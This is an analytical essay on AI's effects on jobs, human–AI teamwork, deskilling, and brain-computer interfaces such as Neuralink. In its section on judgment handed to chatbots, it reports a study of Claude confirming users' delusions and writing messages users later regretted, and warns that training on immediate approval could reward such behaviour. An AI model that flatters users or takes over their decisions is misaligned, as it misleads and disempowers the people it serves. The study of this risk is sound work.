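While people still do some of the bottleneck work, better machines make each person's work more valuable, just as cheaper software made the accountant's last hour more valuable. The most important change for augmentation comes when computers do all the bottleneck work, because output then becomes the sum of what people and computers each contribute. At that point, a better AI assistant raises output by the value of its own computing but doesn't make its user's work more valuable. An augmentation can still raise someone's pay if it adds more work than the computing it uses could have done alone.

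### Comparative advantage

A common reply to forecasts of mass unemployment is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The principle goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a popular version of the argument in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. Even then, the AGI has limited time and computing power, so it might gain by leaving some work to people.

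Suppose a unit of computing can write 100 reports or draw 20 garden plans in an hour, and a person can write one report or draw one plan. In the time the computer takes to draw a plan, it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. The two together therefore produce more if the person draws plans and the computer writes reports. But if the unit of computing costs $2 an hour, it can draw a plan for 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for one. The person still has work, but earns at most 10 cents an hour.

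That guarantees some useful work, as long as people can work at any wage and employing them costs nothing beyond that wage. A minimum wage, or the cost of correcting one mistake, would rule out a job that pays 10 cents an hour. A living wage also has to cover food, housing and energy, which could become more expensive if AI firms compete for land and power.

Restrepo explains why people can't avoid replacement by specialising in tasks that computers leave alone. If computers did half of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, only the computers' half would keep growing. The human half would soon limit overall growth, so firms would assign computers to it as well. Ricardo's example of specialisation had two countries of comparable size. When one country is vastly larger, it produces both goods, and its costs set the price that the small country can charge.

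### New tasks, physical work and human company

In the past, displaced workers found other jobs mainly because new tasks appeared, as the new occupational specialities counted by Autor and Thompson illustrate. Korinek and Suh agree that technology creates new tasks, but argue that these mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI models), for example, combines the old abilities of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. On this view, new jobs protect people only while machines lack at least one of the underlying abilities.

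New jobs are appearing. Ημέρα's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, cites figures from the job site Indeed for "forward-deployed engineers", who fit AI systems to a particular company's needs. Advertisements for them rose by 5,230% between January 2025 and April 2026, though from a low base. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and only about one in seven of them could move to a growing one with little or no retraining.

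Physical work is a second possible refuge. Walking over rough ground has long been harder for machines than calculating, because it takes a great deal of computation even though people do it without thinking. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) reports that employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect 12 million more agricultural workers, 10 million more construction workers and 8 million more nurses by 2032. They expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million. Much of the growth they foresee comes from larger working-age populations and changes in the energy industry. Their expectations don't extend to a time when robots might be as capable as today's AI models.

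Contractor's *US Faces Shortage of Nearly 1.9 Million Skilled Trades Workers* describes a shortage equal to almost a fifth of current employment in 21 trades. The estimate comes from Bring Back the Trades, a group that recruits people into these jobs. Of the 14 occupations the group had newly added, truck driving had the largest shortage, and it is also an obvious target for automation. Office workers who retrain as electricians or roofers would help fill the gaps, but they would also compete with each other, and the premium that scarce skills now earn would shrink. Korinek and Suh expect advances in robotics to affect non-routine manual jobs much as AI affects office work.

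The third refuge is work that buyers specifically want a human to do. Korinek and Suh call these roles "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. But they say this protection could weaken if machines became so much fairer than human judges that keeping the humans would be hard to defend, or if robots became so convincing that customers couldn't tell them from people.

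Restrepo treats the human touch as something that more computing can make up for. The paper's example is an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human instead. The argument is convincing for diagnosing sick children, because parents want the child to get well. It is less convincing when a person is part of what the customer is buying. Someone who goes to hear a friend sing, or who wants forgiveness from a priest, may not accept a perfect imitation. In those cases no amount of computing reproduces the product, and Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply.

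People's earnings would then depend on how much others spend on human company and human work. If buyers always spent a tenth of all income on such services, labour's share would settle at about a tenth and wages would grow with the economy. In the table's example, where output rises elevenfold, the worker would get 1.1, slightly more than before any automation. If spending on human services grew more slowly than income, labour's share would shrink towards zero. Neither paper estimates this demand, and today's high salaries for human work are an uncertain guide to it. Ημέρα mentions that in October 2026 Anthropic offered between $295,000 and $345,000 a year for an executive communications writer, although AI models write quickly and cheaply. But that job includes strategy and advice to executives, so the salary may reflect tasks that AI did less well rather than a wish for a human author.

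Augmentation does little to protect work that customers value because a human does it, and may even make that work less valuable. A faster accountant is worth more to a client, but a concert audience that pays to hear a human voice may lose interest if an implant produces the sound.

### How far automation has come

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. In October they succeeded at 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

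AI agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

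Such rates leave many bottlenecks. If a job consisted of ten tasks and an agent succeeded at each 79% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole job about 9% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 93% on each task to finish half the jobs. Retries would help, but only if a person or a system noticed the failures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that if agents must succeed 80% of the time, they can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from standard benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's figures are compatible with OpenAI's, since an agent can be unreliable on half-hour tasks and still complete many that take an afternoon.

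Neither set of figures isolates what AI can do. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase since March could partly reflect better choices by people. The figures also come from AI companies, whose staff are unusually good at using AI. Nor do the figures distinguish between augmenting researchers and replacing them. EconoTimes reports a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. The researchers who gave that answer presumably felt augmented, even though such a trade might mean replacing some of their colleagues.

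Jobs data have the opposite weakness, because they show what happened to workers but not which tasks AI took over. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, most of the shortfall comes from people not being hired, rather than from layoffs.

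AI is one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap also depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Differences between industries are more informative. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with AI doing junior work, but the industries that use AI most, such as technology, may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

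Strada's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, suggests the opposite. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Both findings could be true. The survey counts employers rather than jobs, so a few large companies that stopped hiring could outweigh many small ones that hired one more graduate. Growing companies may also be more likely to try AI, which would make their hiring weak evidence of AI's effects.

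In another Burning Glass analysis, which Ημέρα summarises, employment in finance, insurance, information technology and professional services has fallen by about 2% since late 2022 while real output has risen by about 16%, so output per worker is up by about 18%. The ten-task example would show the same pattern of fewer people producing more at some point before the tenth task is automated. The pattern could also appear if an industry had bought better software of any kind or dropped its least productive work. Records of how people use AI, such as Anthropic's, can identify the tasks involved but not what happens afterwards to pay or hiring. To establish cause, researchers would need to follow similar firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their performance.

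The report on missing jobs also warns that young people may lose the routine work that gives them experience. In the accountant's firm, juniors used to learn the tenth task by doing the other nine. If software does those nine, experienced accountants may earn more for a while, since few people are learning to replace them. But as they retire, fewer people at the firm will be able to do the tenth task, so the firm will have more reason to buy a machine that can do it.

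## Augmentation without implants: assistants, human–AI teams and lost skills

Most people who augment themselves with AI do it by typing into a chatbot. Researchers can test this kind of augmentation now, by giving the same task to people, to AI systems and to teams of both. Even if an accountant works better with an AI assistant, the firm can also use the assistant alone, so the accountant's job is safe only while the accountant improves on what the assistant produces.

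### The cyborg period

In *Cyborg periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) divide the history of a field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and a human–AI team outperforms either alone. In the AI period, AI is so far ahead that a human partner adds almost nothing or makes the result worse. Fields go through these stages at different times. They thought that global supply chains had been in a cyborg period for decades, and that programming, visual art and trading had arguably entered one by 2023. They expected some fields to pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it, and thought others might never leave it.

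Chess has been through all three periods. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. In the first such match, in 1998, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at using the programs and knowing when to trust them. That skill lost its value as the programs improved, because a person who overruled the program was increasingly likely to be wrong. Kulveit and Hadshar place chess in the AI period, along with go and shogi.

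An employer may end a human–AI partnership while the person still improves the results. Suppose a program makes a serious mistake in 2% of tax files, each mistake costs the firm $1,000, and an accountant's check catches half of them. The check saves an average of $10 a file. If the program's error rate falls to 0.2%, the same check saves $1, and the firm will drop it unless it costs less than that, even though the accountant would still catch half of the remaining mistakes.

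### What teams achieve in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, teams scored 0.64 above people working alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

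On decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it rested on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Which partner was stronger mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

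One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when classifying images of birds. People working alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds, while human–AI teams were right 69% and 90% of the time. If the errors made by people and the AI had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both teams would have had room to beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

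The poor average may be partly due to how researchers set up the teams. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

Newer AI has not changed the average much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. In the October 2026 run, which covers 420 papers, human–AI teams beat unaided people by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the teams fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Teams that divided the work did better, but their experiments may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They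 also excluded anything that had not passed peer review, so many of the AI systems were probably out of date by the time the analysis appeared.

A recent medical trial shows that doctors assisted by AI can be less accurate than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors could name three possible diagnoses for each case. Those without AI included the right one 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

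The doctors in the AI group answered each case before they saw the suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Bad advice did little harm. Of 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. But GPT-5 made few mistakes, so few doctors had to reject a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues also caution that written cases give tidy information about a single illness, whereas real patients' records are fragmentary and full of irrelevant detail.

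Trials in breast screening have been larger and more realistic, but they address a different question. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readings, and the reading workload fell by 44%. This is good for patients and a clear case of augmentation, but the clinic also needs fewer hours of radiologists' work for each woman it screens. No group had its images read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

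People and AI now forecast about equally well, which is when a human–AI team should have the most to gain. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In September, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

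*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the assistant had instructions to be overconfident. The survey also explains how a weaker forecaster can be useful to a stronger one, which is by making different mistakes. If a person's errors have typical size h, the AI's have typical size a, and the correlation between them is r, the average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of

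(h² + a² + 2rha) / 4

Suppose the person and the AI are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.6. Averaging their forecasts then reduces the squared error by 20%. But if the AI improves while the person stays as accurate as before, the average becomes worse than the AI's forecast alone once the person's squared error is more than about 1.5 times the AI's. Giving the person's forecast less weight can extend the cyborg period until the ratio reaches about 2.8, provided that somebody knows the right weight.

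Some human–AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working separately. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in managing stock, in which people and a language model both worked from the recommendations of a standard algorithm. People who also saw the language model's suggestions scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two partners working separately.

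Evidence from coding goes out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial in which 16 experienced developers, working on software they knew well, were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Coding agents now complete many tasks without help, so a new trial would also need to test the agent working alone.

An accountant competing with other accountants should clearly use AI. Competing with the AI itself is harder, and requires something the AI lacks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends asking which partner has relevant information that the other can't get. For example, the accountant may know that a client is about to divorce, or that the client's travel figures are always optimistic, but loses this advantage once the client tells the AI.

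### When a tool becomes part of the mind

A person who produces excellent work with an assistant may be using it to extend their own thinking or just passing on whatever it produces, and the team's score doesn't show which.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that some of a person's thinking takes place outside the head. One example is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination and about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button. Players use the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

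Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

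Four features make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and it is there because he once consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last feature is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Critics deny that the notebook works like memory. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that biological memory reconstructs and regulates what it holds, which a notebook doesn't do. Inga might notice that an address conflicts with something else she remembers, while the notebook would contain both entries. This objection applies less to an AI assistant, which can compare a new note with old ones and point out a conflict.

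If Clark and Chalmers are right, the line between extending a mind and outsourcing its functions is less clear than Bostrom's scenario suggests. They say that the processes of a future memory module plugged into a person's brain would be as much a part of that person's thinking as if they had always been there. By that reasoning, the arithmetic module that an upload rents in Bostrom's scenario would be part of the upload while connected.

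A calculator that someone always carries has the first three features. When the user does a new calculation, they have never accepted its answer before, but they chose what to calculate, know what the answer is for, and would probably notice if a monthly mortgage payment came out at four million dollars. The calculator takes over the arithmetic and extends the user's reasoning about the mortgage.

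A driver who uses a navigation app on every trip may trust it just as automatically, but the driver never accepted the route and may be unable to describe it afterwards. The driver has handed the job of finding the way to the app but still chooses the destination, unless the driver also asks the app where to have dinner and goes to the first place on the list.

An AI that drafts its user's opinions is a harder case. Suppose someone asks it what to think about a new housing law, skims the answer and posts it, and does the same with every other political question. For this person, the AI is as constant, accessible and trusted as Otto's notebook. But the notebook holds conclusions that Otto had already accepted, while the AI supplies conclusions its user has never considered. If prior acceptance, the fourth feature, is unnecessary, the AI's opinions could count as the user's own beliefs, and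 trusting the AI blindly would strengthen the case for counting them. That would be a strange result for anyone who wants to know whether people are still forming opinions.

The fourth feature is therefore the most useful for telling extension from replacement. A user who argues with the draft, throws out half of it and can defend the rest has accepted the opinion before relying on it. An implant that calls an AI agent would shorten the delay, but would not by itself make the user consider the opinion before accepting it. This dependence also gives power to whoever controls the tool. Someone who secretly edited Otto's notebook could change where he goes, and a company that updates a popular model could change what millions of people say about housing. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

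### Do people lose skills that they hand over?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

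The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou also points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

A more careful study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

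| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but their performance without it did not improve.

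The Norwegian result is stronger evidence because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and then took the AI away. It still can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies could also both be right if the Polish doctors became worse mainly at spotting small growths, because the Norwegian measure doesn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm.

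The evidence on writing is thinner. Zhou mentions an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays like those in American college entrance tests. Those who used ChatGPT had the lowest neural engagement. That is to be expected when a tool does part of the work, and it doesn't show that they wrote worse afterwards. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to grade essays the same people later wrote without the tool.

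People may also try less hard on a first answer when they know that help is coming, which can look much like lost skill. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group included the right diagnosis 25.4% of the time before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never got a suggestion. But the AI group had less experience, with a median of 10 years compared with 15, and the trial wasn't designed to measure effort.

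### Judgment handed to a chatbot

People also ask chatbots questions that, unlike arithmetic or polyp detection, have no clear right answer, such as whether to leave a partner or whether a friend has treated them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases of this kind of use in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

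The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a conversation log, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. An AI model rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The first covers distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's delusion. The second covers moral judgments users leave to Claude, and the third covers decisions and actions they leave to it. In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

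Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. People therefore seem to hand over judgment most often in the parts of life where their own values matter most.

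The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since users who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. The AI rater came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

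In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people were leaving ratings. Users rated these conversations positively more often than average, though ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed. Companies that train assistants on immediate approval could therefore reward them for taking over decisions. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and its scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour.

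The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became less able to decide alone. Some users did describe this kind of dependence, including one group who asked whether to shower or eat first.

### When losing a skill is harmless

People have lost many skills without regretting it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people can do now that they have GPS. They don't regard this loss as disempowerment, because a person with GPS can still see the world accurately and act on what matters to them. By this argument, someone with a reliable tool doesn't need to practise the old skill, except for enjoyment.

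To be reliable, an AI assistant also has to be available when it is needed. According to a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find an adenoma by eight percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If a hospital gets that benefit whenever the AI is on and the six-point loss found in Poland whenever it is off, it will find adenomas more often overall than it would have without adopting AI, provided it uses AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies. A hospital that almost always has the AI can therefore accept the lost skill, but a doctor who also works at a clinic without AI has a reason to keep practising without it.

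The argument is weaker when people need the skill to notice that the tool has failed. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an independent test it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed the problem. Sánchez also cites experiments in which wrong advice from AI misled doctors, including some trained to use it. Drivers usually notice a GPS error quickly, but a doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years, and by then may no longer have the skill to see what the AI missed.

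Reliability is harder even to define when an AI is deciding what someone wants. Anyone can check a calculator against another calculator, but a person whose AI concludes that they should leave their marriage has to check that conclusion against their own feelings and judgment. If they have stopped consulting these, they have nothing to compare the answer with. An assistant can still help by asking questions or describing the likely consequences.

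Even when users lose nothing by forgetting a skill, people who made a living from it may earn less, as London's taxi drivers did after digital maps arrived.

Competition may push people to let AI make judgments they would rather make themselves. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human–AI teams before they compete with AI systems that work alone. Suppose a newspaper columnist who lets an AI choose the arguments publishes five columns in the time a rival takes to write one. If editors and readers like the columns equally well, the faster columnist wins, even though the columns may no longer express the opinions of anyone at the newspaper.

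## Brain-computer interfaces and the case for merging with AI

Several prominent technologists think people will fall behind AI because typing questions and reading answers is so slow. They think a direct connection between brain and computer could keep people involved, and they call the result "symbiosis" or "the merge".

### The proposals

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink, which he presents as protection against being overtaken by AI. He called it a "risk mitigation for digital super-intelligence" in a 2021 interview quoted in The Christian Post's *Elon Musk's brain chip startup gets FDA approval to start human trials*. He said people in symbiosis with AI could steer events, or at least keep up with a benign AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his comparison with other primates, which ended up in small habitats and zoos once humans became much smarter.

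Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes his estimate that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before, so the estimate allows for up to about 17,000 words a day. That is plausible for a talkative person. Computers can exchange trillions of bits per second, and Fortune (2024) reports Musk's view that AI would get bored waiting for people, as if it were "talking to a tree". A program can serve other users while it waits, so the bigger problem is probably that the person's employer and competitors may be less willing to wait.

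In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. At one bit per letter, a million bits per second would transmit the text of about two novels every second. In October 2026 he made a vaguer forecast, reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, that the implant's output would far exceed the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

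Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a different argument in *The Merge* (2017). He reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict because only one can be. He would prefer a single team whose members all care about each other's well-being. Merging could mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thinks it has already begun with phones and social media. If merging fails, people may be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

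However, an electrode doesn't give a person and an AI the same interests. Altman himself describes struggling to resist algorithms that served their creators' goals through his phone, and an implant could carry the same algorithms. A merger also wouldn't prevent other people from building AI systems with no human members, and those systems would compete with the merged team.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expected somebody to build a superintelligent AI eventually, unless a world government could stop every small group with a few computers. He argued that people using tools with their hands couldn't compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, but that brain-computer interfaces could shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. In a passage quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik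 Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin also argued that people who give feedback at each step have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, which then has fewer chances to act against human values. He thought this kind of collaboration was the most natural way for people to keep "meaningful agency" and not become pets.

Buterin himself argues that civilisations where humans take a back seat would outperform those where humans insist on control, because a person giving orders to a superintelligent machine is less intelligent and knows less than the machine. Requiring human feedback at each step is a way of insisting on control, so it would be a disadvantage unless merging made the feedback very fast, or good enough to be worth the delay.

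Nielsen replies that chess programs are vastly better than people and chess is very competitive, yet people still run the game and hold the world championship. But chess organisers can exclude computers because the public wants to see people play, whereas a client buying a tax return usually has no reason to prefer that a person prepare it. Nielsen is more pessimistic than Buterin about merging with AI. He expects technology to concentrate power among the people who make the tools, even if the software is open source, because few users have the skill or time to change it.

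The policy writer Dean Ball described a milder version in *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. Ball expects everyone to become something like the chief executive of a company with thousands of AI employees. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with the information and complexity this would produce, though he admits nobody knows whether it would be enough. He expects non-surgical devices to be more practical than implants, and allows that a better user interface might be all people need.

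Ball also suggests that a closer connection would let AI use people's tacit knowledge, the things they know but can't explain. This would improve the AI but could weaken the person's position. If a device read an accountant's knowledge of a client from their brain, the accountant would lose their advantage over the AI.

### How an implant turns brain activity into commands

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026). A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and starts voluntary movements, while avoiding blood vessels. In many people with paralysis, the motor cortex still becomes active when they try to move, but the signals no longer reach the muscles.

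The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. A neuron might fire 30 times a second when the user tries to move a hand to the right and 10 times a second when the user tries to move it to the left. A rate of 25 would then suggest a movement to the right. One neuron is too unreliable to steer a cursor, so software known as a decoder combines the signals from many electrodes. In a simple decoder, the cursor's horizontal speed is

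v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + c

Here r₁ to rₙ are the firing rates at the n electrodes, w₁ to wₙ are weights, and c is a constant. A second equation of the same kind gives the vertical speed. Calibration sets the weights. The user tries to make a series of known movements, such as following a dot across the screen, and the software finds the weights that best reproduce those movements. Afterwards, the implant sends its data wirelessly to the decoder, which applies both equations many times a second.

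The weights soon become outdated because the signals change with the electrodes' position and the state of the user's body. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week on calibration, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company has since trained neural networks on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to find patterns that remain stable as the raw signals drift. Some participants now need only about 10 minutes of calibration a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

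Patterns from one brain may also be useful for another. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes a test in which Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to a second, leaving 99% of its parameters unchanged. The transferred model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder, so better software can improve an implant already in someone's head.

### How fast the devices are

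Researchers often compare cursor control by its achieved bit rate:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

N is the number of targets on the screen, C the number of correct selections, E the number of incorrect ones, and t the time in seconds. The logarithm converts each choice into bits, so a choice among eight targets counts as three. The formula leaves out one target because a keyboard needs a delete key. It subtracts the errors because the user has to make another selection to undo each one.

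On a grid of 1,225 targets, a user who makes 63 correct selections and three wrong ones in a minute has a net score of 60, or one per second. Each net selection counts for log₂(1,224) bits, so the user's rate is about 10.3 bits per second. On a keyboard with 30 keys, the same net score would give only 4.9 bits per second. Scores from different layouts are therefore hard to compare, and the formula gives selecting a random square the same credit as selecting a word in a letter.

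In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant it calls P15 had set a record of 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. Reaching that rate on a grid of 1,225 targets would take about 66 net correct selections a minute. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as typical for able-bodied people with a mouse, so P15 was between 13% and 42% faster. This compares one participant's best result with other people's ordinary performance, and both figures come from Neuralink. Matching a mouse is an enormous gain for people who can't move their hands, but people who can would get little in return for brain surgery.

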